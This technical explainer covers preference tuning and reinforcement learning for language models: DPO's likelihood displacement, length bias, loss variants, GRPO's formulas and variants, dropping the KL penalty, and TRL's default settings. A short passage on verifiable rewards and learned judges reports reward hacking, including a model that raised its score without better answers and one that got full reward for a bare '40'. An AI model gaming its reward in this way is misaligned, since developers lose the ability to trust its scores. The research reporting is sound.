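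Suppose four candidates for the next token have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. The gradient lowers that token's score and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability. If a step of size 1 changed the scores directly, the probabilities would become about 0.89, 0.087, 0.021 and 0.002. The most probable token gains nine percentage points, while the middle two lose almost half their probability, although nothing in the data marked them as worse. If the preferred answer uses one of the middle tokens, it becomes less probable too. Ren calls this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the rejected answer is already improbable, as happens late in DPO training or when another model wrote the pairs.

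The upward push on the preferred answer cancels the effect for a single token that follows the same text in both answers. Once the answers diverge, their later tokens follow different texts, so the cancellation is no longer exact. Ren tested this with a toy model of 16 tokens trained on random sequences, half of them pushed up and half pushed down. The model's predictions still became more concentrated on a few tokens.

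Ren found similar behaviour in larger models, training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with SFT and then DPO. During DPO, preferred answers, rejected answers and even unrelated text became less probable, while sequences made up of the model's most probable token at each position became more probable. This may explain why some models repeat themselves after long DPO training.

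It also suggests why fresh answers help, since a model is likely to assign fairly high probability to its own rejected answers. Ren tried a remedy that takes less compute, running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of a model with ordinary SFT in 69 per cent of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge, and in 60 per cent with Claude. As Ren warns, this is risky if the rejected answers contain harmful material, because the model first learns to produce them.

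The two explanations are compatible. Similar answers can cause displacement even with a single token, where Ren's squeezing cancels out. Squeezing can also build up over long answers and many examples. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that displacement is a particular problem in mathematics, where few answers are correct and lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones.

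A common countermeasure is to add an SFT loss on the preferred answer. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tested this on Qwen3.5-4B with financial documents. The preferred answers kept roughly their original probability, and over 96 per cent of the margin came from lowering the probability of the rejected ones. The model's accuracy still fell by 0.55 points at extracting details from filings, 3.52 points at writing structured tool calls and 30 points at sorting queries into five categories. Most of the preferred answers in training were long analyses, while the sorting task required a bare label and had no training pairs. The SFT term therefore did not protect behaviour outside the training data. Yuan ran no version without it, so the experiment can't show which part of the loss caused the damage.

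*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two halves of the DPO loss and suggests that the half that pushes down rejected answers helps DPO generalise better than SFT.

### Longer answers

An answer's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. If each token gains 0.02, a 50-token answer gains 1 and a 200-token answer gains 4. Training can therefore widen the margin more easily when the preferred answer is long, even if people liked it for other reasons. Many annotators also favour longer answers, which is a second source of bias towards length.

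Park and Ermon (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO heavily exploited response length. They added a term to counter this, which improved length-controlled win rates by up to 20 per cent. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, attributed part of the problem to the DPO loss. They computed the log ratios from a sample of tokens to remove the effect of length, and reported improvements of 5 to 12 per cent over DPO.

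### Variants of the loss

Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to DPO. Four common ones are identity policy optimisation (IPO), Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO).

| Method | Data needed | Reference model | How the loss works |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | Keeps widening the gap between the log ratios, with less and less force |
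| IPO | Pairs | Yes | Penalises the squared distance of the gap from a target, 1/(2β) |
| KTO | Single answers labelled good or bad | Yes | Raises good answers and lowers bad ones, relative to the model's average divergence from the reference |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | Combines SFT on the preferred answer with a term that favours its odds over the rejected answer's |
| SimPO | Pairs | No | Compares average log-probability per token and asks for a lead of at least γ |

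With β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5, the same as the gap in the worked example, so IPO would stop there while DPO would keep widening it. KTO suits firms that have thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but no direct comparisons. In DPO, the reward can be higher for the less probable of two answers. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that SimPO avoids this mismatch by using the answer's average log-probability as the reward, which also removes the advantage of length alone.

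*SimPO* (2024) reports that its method consistently outperformed competitors, but a later comparison did not find a consistent advantage. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with DPO and 19 variants. At 1.5 billion parameters, none of the variants was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was 11.5 percentage points worse. At 7 billion, SimPO came first with 85.8 per cent to DPO's 83.9. On general tests outside mathematics, the methods differed by less than one point at both sizes. Li used β = 0.1 for SimPO, but its developers found that a value as high as 10 worked better in some settings, so the choice of β may partly explain SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion parameters.

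The effect of a method also depends on the model, so one that worked on one model may not be safe to use on another. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six methods to three small chat models. DPO changed the models' average scores on a conversation test by no more than 0.14 points. ORPO barely changed SmolLM3's score but cut Llama 3.2 3B's from 6.33 to 2.12. In Li's comparison, by contrast, ORPO had the highest average of all the variants at 1.5 billion parameters.

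### Preference tuning in new domains

In an early test of transfer to a different kind of text, DPO did better than PPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones 36 per cent of the time, and preferred the PPO model's summaries 26 per cent of the time.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the move from Reddit to news with newer models. They report win rates against human summaries for Llama 3.1 8B trained only on Reddit data:

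| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |

The large gap between DPO's scores on Reddit posts and news comes mostly from its high Reddit score, although Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO over-specialises. On news, it did about as well as GRPO and 22 points better than SFT alone. The gap also depends on the model. With OLMo 3 7B, the same SFT and DPO recipe produced almost no gap, but recipes that included news data in the SFT stage produced gaps of 21 and 31 points.

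*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) found better transfer than Karouzos and colleagues did. It trained LLaMA-7B on varied instructions and safety data, then tested it on unfamiliar instruction sets. DPO and KTO preserved factual accuracy best and SFT alone did worst, while ORPO transferred poorly, especially on safety. The broader training data may explain some of the difference, since Karouzos and colleagues used only one kind of text in preference training.

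Synthetic data from the new domain can narrow the gap. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model write summaries of news articles and used them as the preferred answers for both SFT and DPO. Llama's win rate on news rose from 58.09 to 78.50 per cent, and a tenth of the synthetic data worked almost as well. But its summaries became much more alike. About 10 per cent followed the larger model's stock pattern of opening with "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2 per cent of summaries from models trained on Reddit data. The judge model did not penalise this because each summary read well on its own.

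## How group-relative policy optimisation works

In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several new answers to each prompt during training, whereas DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers. A program scores the new answers, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO as an alternative to PPO that needs less computing power, and used it to improve a 7-billion-parameter model at mathematics.

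### Why there is no value model

Reinforcement learning methods subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from the reward an answer received, because a model should learn less from a good answer if it already gives good answers often. The difference is called the advantage. Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A baseline that doesn't depend on the answer makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

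PPO takes its baseline from a value model, a second network, typically about as large as the language model, that learns to predict the final reward from each unfinished answer. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, count up to four models in memory during PPO: the language model, the reference model, the value model and the reward model. The value model is also hard to train, because it has to predict the reward accurately at every token, but the reward usually arrives only after the last one.

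GRPO replaces the value model's prediction with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. This saves memory but requires generating more text. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question.

### One training step

A step starts with a batch of prompts. For each prompt x, the current model, π_old, writes G answers, y₁ to y_G, and a reward function gives them the scores r₁ to r_G. The program then computes the advantage of each answer:

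A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean and standard deviation cover only the G answers to that prompt. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage, because the score applies to the answer as a whole. The program then changes the weights to increase this objective:

J = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t { min( w_it · A_i, clip(w_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) − β · D_it } ]

w_it = π(y_it | x, y_i,<t) / π_old(y_it | x, y_i,<t)

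E is the average over prompts and sampled groups. The two sums average over the answers in a group and over the |y_i| tokens of each answer. The ratio w_it is a token's probability under the model in training, π, divided by its probability when the answer was sampled. It starts at 1 and reaches 1.1 if the token becomes 10 per cent more probable.

Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. ε is often 0.2, so the clip function keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. When a token has a positive advantage and its ratio passes 1.2, the objective stops rising, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. The same happens when a token has a negative advantage and its ratio falls below 0.8. The minimum in the formula makes clipping one-sided, so if a token in a good answer has become less probable, its gradient remains and can correct the error.

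Ratios differ from 1 only when the program makes several updates from the same answers. Shao and colleagues made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect in their experiment. Reusing answers is attractive because generating them uses the most resources of any step, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

The last term is the KL penalty, with weight β. D_it estimates the divergence from the reference model at one token:

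D_it = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

Here π_ref and π stand for the two models' probabilities for that token. If the model in training gives it 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, D_it is 0.5 + 0.693 − 1, or 0.193. If the probabilities are equal, D_it is zero. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward. GRPO keeps it separate from the reward, so it doesn't affect the advantages.

With β = 0.04 and about 144,000 questions, this procedure raised the DeepSeekMath model's accuracy from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on school mathematics and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on competition problems. It also raised accuracy on a Chinese mathematics test from 84.6 to 88.8 per cent, although the reinforcement learning data came only from the two English datasets.

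### A worked example

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 · 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantage is (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 for each correct answer and (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each wrong one. The eight advantages add up to zero, apart from rounding.

These figures use the population standard deviation. Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 and gives +1.62 and −0.54. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 would give the same figures, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards.

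Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show what the formula does with right-or-wrong scores. Before clipping and the KL penalty come into play, a prompt's contribution to the gradient is:

g = σ · (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here k is the number of correct answers, and s₊ and s₋ are the average gradients of log-probability for the correct and wrong answers. The difference s₊ − s₋ sets the direction of the update, and σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, scales it. With eight answers, σ is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.433 when two are and 0.331 when one is.

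### When all answers score alike

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) A collapsed group like this takes as much compute to generate as any other, but its rewards contribute nothing to the update. *ExTra* (2026) proves that only the KL penalty remains, if there is one. A group of uniformly bad answers therefore gets the same zero signal as a group of uniformly good ones, which *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out for models that GRPO is meant to make safer.

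If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers collapses with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, this is 0.8 per cent at p = 0.5, 10 per cent at p = 0.25 and 66 per cent at p = 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44 per cent of groups of eight would collapse.

Larger groups help, but they require the model to generate more answers. If the model solves a problem half the time, 11 answers provide 95 per cent of the average update that a very large group would give. If it solves the problem 5 per cent of the time, it takes 69 answers to reach the same percentage. The share of collapsed groups can also grow during training, as more problems become ones that the model always solves.

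Problems of medium difficulty are therefore the most useful. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorted problems by how often two Qwen2.5-Math models solved them in eight attempts. Training on the medium group brought the largest gains and training on the hard group the smallest. Training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full dataset. Hugging Face plans to make TRL warn users when the standard deviation of rewards within groups is close to zero.

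### Verifiable rewards and learned judges

GRPO works with any reward function. Shao and colleagues used a learned reward model, but later work on mathematics and code relies mostly on verifiable rewards, which come from checking, for example, whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) uses a typical scheme, in which a mathematics answer earns 0.67 for the correct result and 0.33 for the required format. Code earns 1 if it passes every test. Otherwise, it earns the fraction it passes of up to ten tests.

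A parser may reject a correct formula because it is written differently from the stored solution. *DAPO* (2025), a GRPO variant, avoided this by rewriting its 17,000 problems so that every answer was an integer. Partial credit for format can also misdirect training. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong but one has the right format, dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get, and the model learns only formatting from the group.

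Many tasks, such as giving medical advice or writing an essay, have no such check. For these, developers use a reward model or ask another language model to grade the answer, often against a rubric (a list of criteria). *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses rubrics for open-ended answers. Grading with a model works for far more tasks, but the scores only approximate quality.

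A model can learn to raise its score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure, a problem known as reward hacking. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model against a reward model built from about 700,000 human preferences. Under GRPO, the reward and the KL divergence from the reference model both rose quickly, which led them to suspect reward hacking. The evidence is indirect, since the GRPO model scored about the same on a separate chat test (46.8) as a model that had diverged much less from the reference model (46.7).

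Verifiable rewards are harder to exploit, but a check on the final answer can still reward bad reasoning. In the study of problem difficulty, a model answered a hard geometry problem with just "40" and earned full reward without any of the required steps. Some models trained on a single hard problem became worse at other problems. A mathematics checker also gives no reward for behaviour it doesn't examine, such as refusing harmful requests.

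### Variants that change the averages

Most GRPO variants keep the group of answers and alter one or two parts of the formula:

| Variant | What it changes | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Removes the division by answer length and by standard deviation | Long wrong answers, uneven weighting of prompts |
| RLOO | Compares each answer with the average of the others | Cost and complexity of PPO |
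| REINFORCE++ | Divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch | Noisy estimates from small groups |
| DAPO | Raises the upper clipping limit, replaces collapsed groups and weights all tokens equally | Loss of variety, wasted prompts |
| GSPO | Uses one probability ratio per answer | Unstable training of large models |
| CISPO | Clips the ratio but keeps every token's gradient | Tokens that clipping removes from training |
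| SAPO | Replaces the clipping limit with a smooth one | Unstable training of large models |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified two biases in GRPO and proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). One bias comes from the factor 1/|y_i|, which divides an answer's advantage by its length in tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a weight of −0.0058 when the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 when it has 1,000. Long wrong answers are thus penalised less per token, and the model can drift towards them. This bias may explain part of the growth in answer length during training, which many researchers had seen as a sign of better reasoning. In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy.

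The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives a larger advantage to an answer that stands out in a nearly unanimous group. A lone correct answer among eight gets +2.65, while correct answers in an even split get +1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that nearly unanimous groups get larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only of the answer that stands out. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a prompt with one correct answer in eight has 66 per cent of the weight of an evenly split prompt, compared with 44 per cent without the division.

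This extra weight may not be a fault. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved success on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO made little progress on them. The practical difference can be small. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. Two Dr. GRPO runs reached accuracies of 52.9 and 54.4 per cent, against 52.6 per cent for standard GRPO, a gap no larger than the variation between runs.

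RLOO, or REINFORCE leave-one-out, uses the average reward of the other G − 1 answers as the baseline. In the worked example, the advantages are 1 − 1/7 = +0.857 and 0 − 2/7 = −0.286. Subtracting the full group's mean, as Dr. GRPO does, gives +0.75 and −0.25. The RLOO values are 8/7 times as large, and changing the learning rate can compensate for this difference. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the main remaining differences from GRPO are where the KL penalty enters and whether the method clips ratios. Ahmadian and colleagues, who brought RLOO to language models, found that clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average in their preference training with PPO, and that removing it made no meaningful difference.

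REINFORCE++ addresses the problem of calculating each standard deviation from only a few answers. If a reward model gives eight answers nearly identical scores, dividing by their tiny standard deviation can make trivial differences count as much as large ones. Hu and colleagues warn that advantages can explode in this case, although no advantage in a group of eight can exceed √7, or about 2.65. The version of REINFORCE++ for reasoning tasks subtracts the group mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which often contains 1,000 answers or more.

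Hu and colleagues tested this by training on only 30 competition problems. The model trained with GRPO solved 95 per cent of them but none of the following year's, while the one trained with REINFORCE++ solved 71 per cent and 2.5 per cent. Such a small dataset is easy to memorise, so the result is weak evidence about normal use. When they trained on a larger mathematics dataset, REINFORCE++ scored 21.0 per cent on competition problems, compared with 19.0 per cent for GRPO. On problems like those in training, it scored 72 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for GRPO.

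### Variants that change sampling and clipping

The developers of DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimisation), at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found that under GRPO the answers to a prompt soon became nearly identical. They attribute this to the upper clipping limit on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1. DAPO raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8, because a looser lower limit would let training eliminate unlikely tokens.

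DAPO also discards collapsed groups and samples new prompts until every group in the batch is mixed. It averages the loss over all tokens instead of first averaging within each answer, so every token counts equally, regardless of the answer's length. Finally, it changes how it scores answers that reach the length limit, since a sound argument that was cut off would otherwise count as a failure.

On a 2024 mathematics competition, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters scored 30 per cent with plain GRPO and 50 per cent with all of DAPO's changes. The final addition, dynamic sampling, raised the score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single change. The developers added the changes in only one order, so the individual contributions are uncertain. Dynamic sampling requires more generated answers per update, but in the developers' tests the model reached the same score sooner with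 it.

GSPO, or group sequence policy optimisation, changes the probability ratio. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that a ratio based on one sampled token is mostly noise, which accumulates over long answers and can ruin a model beyond repair. The reward applies to the whole answer, so GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

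s_i = ( π(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x) )^(1/|y_i|)

Suppose each token of a 1,000-token answer becomes 0.1 per cent more probable. The whole answer is then 2.7 times as probable, but each token's ratio is only 1.001, well below GRPO's upper limit of 1.2. GSPO's ratio for the whole answer is also 1.001, but Zheng and colleagues set its upper limit at 1.0004, so a good answer would stop contributing to the gradient. In their experiment, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but learned faster.

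GSPO is especially useful for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model, about 10 per cent of the experts used for the same answer changed after each update, which made token ratios change sharply. Unlike GSPO, GRPO needed a workaround that recorded and reused the old choice of experts. The Qwen team used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

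Later work qualifies this explanation. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with GSPO's clipping but without using the ratio to weight the gradient. The learning curves with and without the weighting mostly overlapped, so GSPO's benefit seems to come from clipping whole answers. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that a single ratio per answer hides differences between tokens and that GSPO's tight clipping limits can slow learning. When training uses each batch for only one update, all ratios are 1, so the choice between GRPO and GSPO hardly matters.

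DAPO and GSPO were common in research papers in late 2026, and newer variants were also in use. CISPO limits the size of the ratio but lets every token contribute to the gradient. SAPO, also from the Qwen team, gradually reduces a token's influence as its ratio moves away from 1, according to *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026). No variant is clearly best. On a test of medical answers with Qwen3-8B, DAPO scored 45.2, GSPO 44.3 and CISPO 42.4. In *CorrGRPO* (2026), DAPO averaged 50.7 per cent on four coding tests and CISPO averaged 50.3 per cent.

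### Dropping the KL penalty

Many developers now set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty from the objective. The case for this depends on the kind of reward. With a learned reward model, the penalty keeps the model being trained close to text that the reward model can score, and Ahmadian and colleagues call it crucial. A rule that compares final answers works equally well on any text, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* concludes that such rewards make the penalty unnecessary. The developers of DAPO add that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point.

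Without the penalty, the program doesn't need a reference model. This frees about 16 GB of memory for an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight, and avoids a forward pass through the reference model for every answer. With LoRA, dropping the penalty frees little memory, because the program can recover the reference model by switching off the added matrices.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that KL penalties have become less common with verifiable rewards and that many projects turn them off. *AgentMath* (2025) and *HarnessSQL* (2026), which train models to use tools and query databases, both omit the penalty. Other papers keep it: *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* uses a weight of 0.001, *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) uses the original 0.04, and *ReviewGuard* (2026), on peer review, uses 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation.

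Clipping can't replace the penalty, because it compares the model with the version that generated the latest answers, while the penalty compares it with the model before training. A token's probability could rise by 20 per cent in each of ten successive batches, ending about six times as high, without ever passing the clipping limit. With β = 0, only the learning rate, the number of steps and the disappearance of the signal in collapsed groups limit the total change.

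Even when β is positive, the penalty measures divergence only on answers to the training prompts. The usual arguments for dropping it are about reward accuracy, the resources needed for training and task performance, not whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

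## What the open toolkits standardise

Most people who fine-tune a model use a free toolkit rather than writing the loss functions themselves. The toolkit tokenises their data, computes the loss, updates the weights and logs training progress. A user can start a run with a few lines of code that name a model, a dataset and a method. Every other setting has a default value, and several of these defaults affect how much the fine-tuned model differs from the original chat model.

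### The main toolkits

TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning) comes from Hugging Face, a company that also runs a large download site for open-weight models. Version 1.0 appeared on 31 March 2026, more than six years after the first code, and offers over 75 training methods. Axolotl and Unsloth build on TRL. Axolotl users describe a whole run in one configuration file. According to Hugging Face, Unsloth makes training up to twice as fast and uses up to 70 per cent less graphics memory.

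When it released version 1.0, Hugging Face compared TRL with eight other systems, including these six:

| Toolkit | SFT | Preference methods | Reinforcement learning | Equipment | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Yes | DPO, KTO, ORPO and others | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | One graphics processor | 3.0 million |
| LLaMA-Factory | Yes | DPO, KTO and ORPO, through TRL | PPO, through TRL | Low, single script | 25,600 |
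| torchtune | Yes | DPO | PPO | Low, single script | 370,900 |
| OpenRLHF | Yes | DPO | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ | Ray, software that coordinates many machines | 3,600 |
| veRL | Yes | None | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, DAPO and others | Ray and a separate program to generate answers | 101,600 |
| PRIME-RL | Yes | None | A form of GRPO | A separate server to generate answers | Not available |
| Tinker | Building blocks only | Building blocks only | Building blocks only | None, runs as a cloud service | 363,300 |

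Hugging Face was comparing its own product with others, and some of the ratings are its judgement. Downloads are a crude measure of use. LLaMA-Factory had by far the most stars (bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, with 69,000 to TRL's 17,800, but few package downloads, perhaps because many users copy the code directly from GitHub. The systems also serve different users. veRL can spread one model over many machines, and its developers have tested it on a model with 671 billion parameters, whereas LLaMA-Factory and torchtune suit someone with a single computer.

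On the day of the comparison, the latest release of OpenRLHF was a day old, veRL's was a week old, PRIME-RL's was seven weeks old, LLaMA-Factory's was three months old and torchtune's was 11 months old. However, torchtune's developers had changed its code within the past week.

TRL has changed quickly since then, with 14 feature releases in a little over five months. It had reached version 1.14 by 10 September, when Dirhoussi's *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (2026) described one of its new features. oaoage's *TRL* (2026) summarises a Hugging Face recipe from November that trains four agents sharing one small Qwen3 model. Training takes about five hours on two graphics processors and costs about $50.

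### Stable and experimental code

TRL has a stable part and an experimental part. The stable part follows semantic versioning, so changes that would break users' existing code have to wait for a new first version number, such as 2.0. At version 1.0, it contained trainers (components that each run one method) for SFT, DPO, reward models, RLOO and GRPO. Anything in the experimental part may change or disappear without notice, according to Hugging Face's *TRL* package page.

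A method moves to the stable part if enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. KTO was a candidate for this move in March, and the package page for version 1.11 already shows it being loaded from the stable part. PPO is older than DPO and GRPO, which were meant to simplify it, but the June 2026 list of trainers in Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation marks it as experimental.

The two-part design reflects how often the field has changed. Reward models were essential to PPO, unnecessary in DPO and often replaced by simple checks in GRPO, so a program structure built around them would have become outdated twice. Hugging Face therefore keeps shared structure to a minimum and accepts duplicated code. Large parts of the RLOO and GRPO trainers are almost identical, and the DPO and KTO trainers each have their own code for preparing data. Programmers usually avoid such duplication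 because they have to make every correction twice, but it lets a researcher read or change one method without understanding the others.

TRL once had a common interface for judges, the models or rules that compare answers, but almost nobody used it because it didn't match how people evaluated their models.

### Data formats, templates and masks

Each method needs data in a particular form. For SFT, an example can be plain text, a list of messages, or a prompt with a completion (the answer to learn). DPO needs a prompt with a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* gives the example prompt "The sky is", with "blue" as the chosen answer and "green" as the rejected one. GRPO needs only prompts, because the model writes the answers, but the user also has to supply at least one reward function, which can be a learned reward model or a short program that scores each answer.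 One example in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* counts the answer's tokens, so training with it would make answers longer. If there are several reward functions, TRL adds up their scores, with weights if the user sets them.

TRL automatically applies the model's chat template to conversational data, which prevents the mismatched markup that makes chat models perform badly. If a pretrained model has no template, the user can copy one from another model. Some pretrained models come with a template but use a different end token from the one in the template. The user then has to set the right token, or the trained model may not stop at the end of its answer.

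The loss mask is less predictable because it depends on how the dataset is formatted. By default, if an SFT dataset stores prompts and completions separately, TRL trains only on the completions. If it stores the same conversation as a list of messages, TRL trains on everything, including what the user wrote. Training only on the assistant's messages then requires the `assistant_only_loss` setting.

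According to older versions of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, users of the answer-only setting had to write out the exact text that introduces each answer so that the program could find where the answer began. The current method uses markers in the chat template instead. TRL adds them for well-known model families, and a Hugging Face post on version 1.3 lists new templates for Gemma, Phi-3 and others. For models without these templates, users have to check for the markers themselves.

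By default, TRL also keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each SFT or DPO example. Longer examples lose the end of the answer, including the token that teaches the model to stop.

### Adapters and generated answers

To use LoRA, the user adds one argument to the trainer, and a separate Hugging Face library, PEFT, creates the small added matrices. TRL's default learning rates are meant for full fine-tuning, so Hugging Face suggests raising them for LoRA, to about 0.0001 for SFT (five times the default) and about 0.00001 for DPO (ten times the default). The fivefold increase for SFT is smaller than either estimate reported earlier.

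In GRPO, TRL can use vLLM, a program for running language models quickly, to generate answers, either on the same graphics processors or on separate ones. The two programs round numbers differently, so vLLM may give a token a slightly different probability from the one TRL computes for the same weights. The answers then come from a slightly different model from the one being trained, which can make training unstable. By default, TRL corrects for this by limiting or dropping the contribution of answers whose probabilities differ too much between the two programs.

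In March, TRL mostly generated a batch of answers, scored it and updated the weights before generating the next. Since then, Hugging Face has added a trainer to it that generates and trains at the same time. Dirhoussi describes how version 1.14 can send only the LoRA matrices to the machines that generate answers. At rank 1, these matrices take up a few megabytes, so the machines can exchange them through ordinary file storage.

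### Default settings that affect drift

These are the defaults in TRL's documentation from mid-2026:

| Setting | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Epochs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| β | None | 0.1 | 0 |
| Loss type | Cross-entropy | Original DPO loss | "dapo" |
| Tokens that count | Completions, or whole conversations | Both answers | The model's own answers |
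| Length limit | 1,024 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 256 tokens per answer |
| Examples per step on one processor | 8 | 8 pairs | 8 answers to one prompt |
| LoRA | Off | Off | Off |
| Evaluation during training | Off | Off | Off |

With 5,000 examples and one GPU, the SFT defaults run for 1,875 steps. AdamW typically moves a weight by at most the learning rate per step, so SFT can move the weights about 20 times as far as DPO in the same number of steps. The SFT default of three epochs is also more than the roughly two at which O'Neill and colleagues found the lowest held-out loss.

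In TRL, the default reference model for DPO is the model as it was before training. An option, off by default, replaces the reference every 512 steps with a mixture of 60 per cent current model and 40 per cent old reference. After three updates, the original chat model's direct share of the mixture is 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent, so the loss no longer ties the model closely to its starting point. TRL also offers 15 types of DPO loss and lets users combine them. Users can add an SFT loss on the preferred answers, the common countermeasure to likelihood displacement, with one setting, but it is off by default.

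TRL's version of GRPO differs from the DeepSeekMath paper's. It samples eight answers per prompt instead of 64. The "dapo" loss averages over all tokens, but the default upper clipping limit is 1.2 instead of DAPO's 1.28. Most importantly for drift, β is zero, and according to Hugging Face, TRL then doesn't load a reference model.

Clipping has no effect at the default settings either, because TRL makes only one update from each batch of answers. TRL does cap the size of each gradient. On one GPU, each step covers a single prompt, so if all eight answers get the same score, the rewards provide no training signal for that step.

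Under the 256-token limit, a model that reasons at length will often run out of space before it answers, and a reward function that checks for the final answer will score the response as wrong. Training would then favour short reasoning whether or not the user wanted it.

### How a default becomes common practice

One reason defaults spread is that users don't change them. The quick-start script for GRPO specifies only a chat model, a dataset of mathematics problems and a reward function that checks the answer. Anyone who copies it uses the default of no KL penalty, and may not know that the method has one.

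Defaults also pass from one toolkit to another. The Axolotl configuration file in *GRPO Training* has its GRPO settings in a section called "trl". A change to a TRL default before version 1.0 could immediately affect Axolotl and Unsloth users, which is one reason Hugging Face gives for promising stability. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* lists the same loss type and within-group reward scaling as TRL.

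EasyDeL, another training library, uses many of TRL's setting names and the same default SFT learning rate, and it also leaves answer-only loss off by default. But EasyDeL's *grpo config* sets β to 0.04, the value Shao and colleagues used. Moving a GRPO script from EasyDeL to TRL without setting β would therefore remove the KL penalty.

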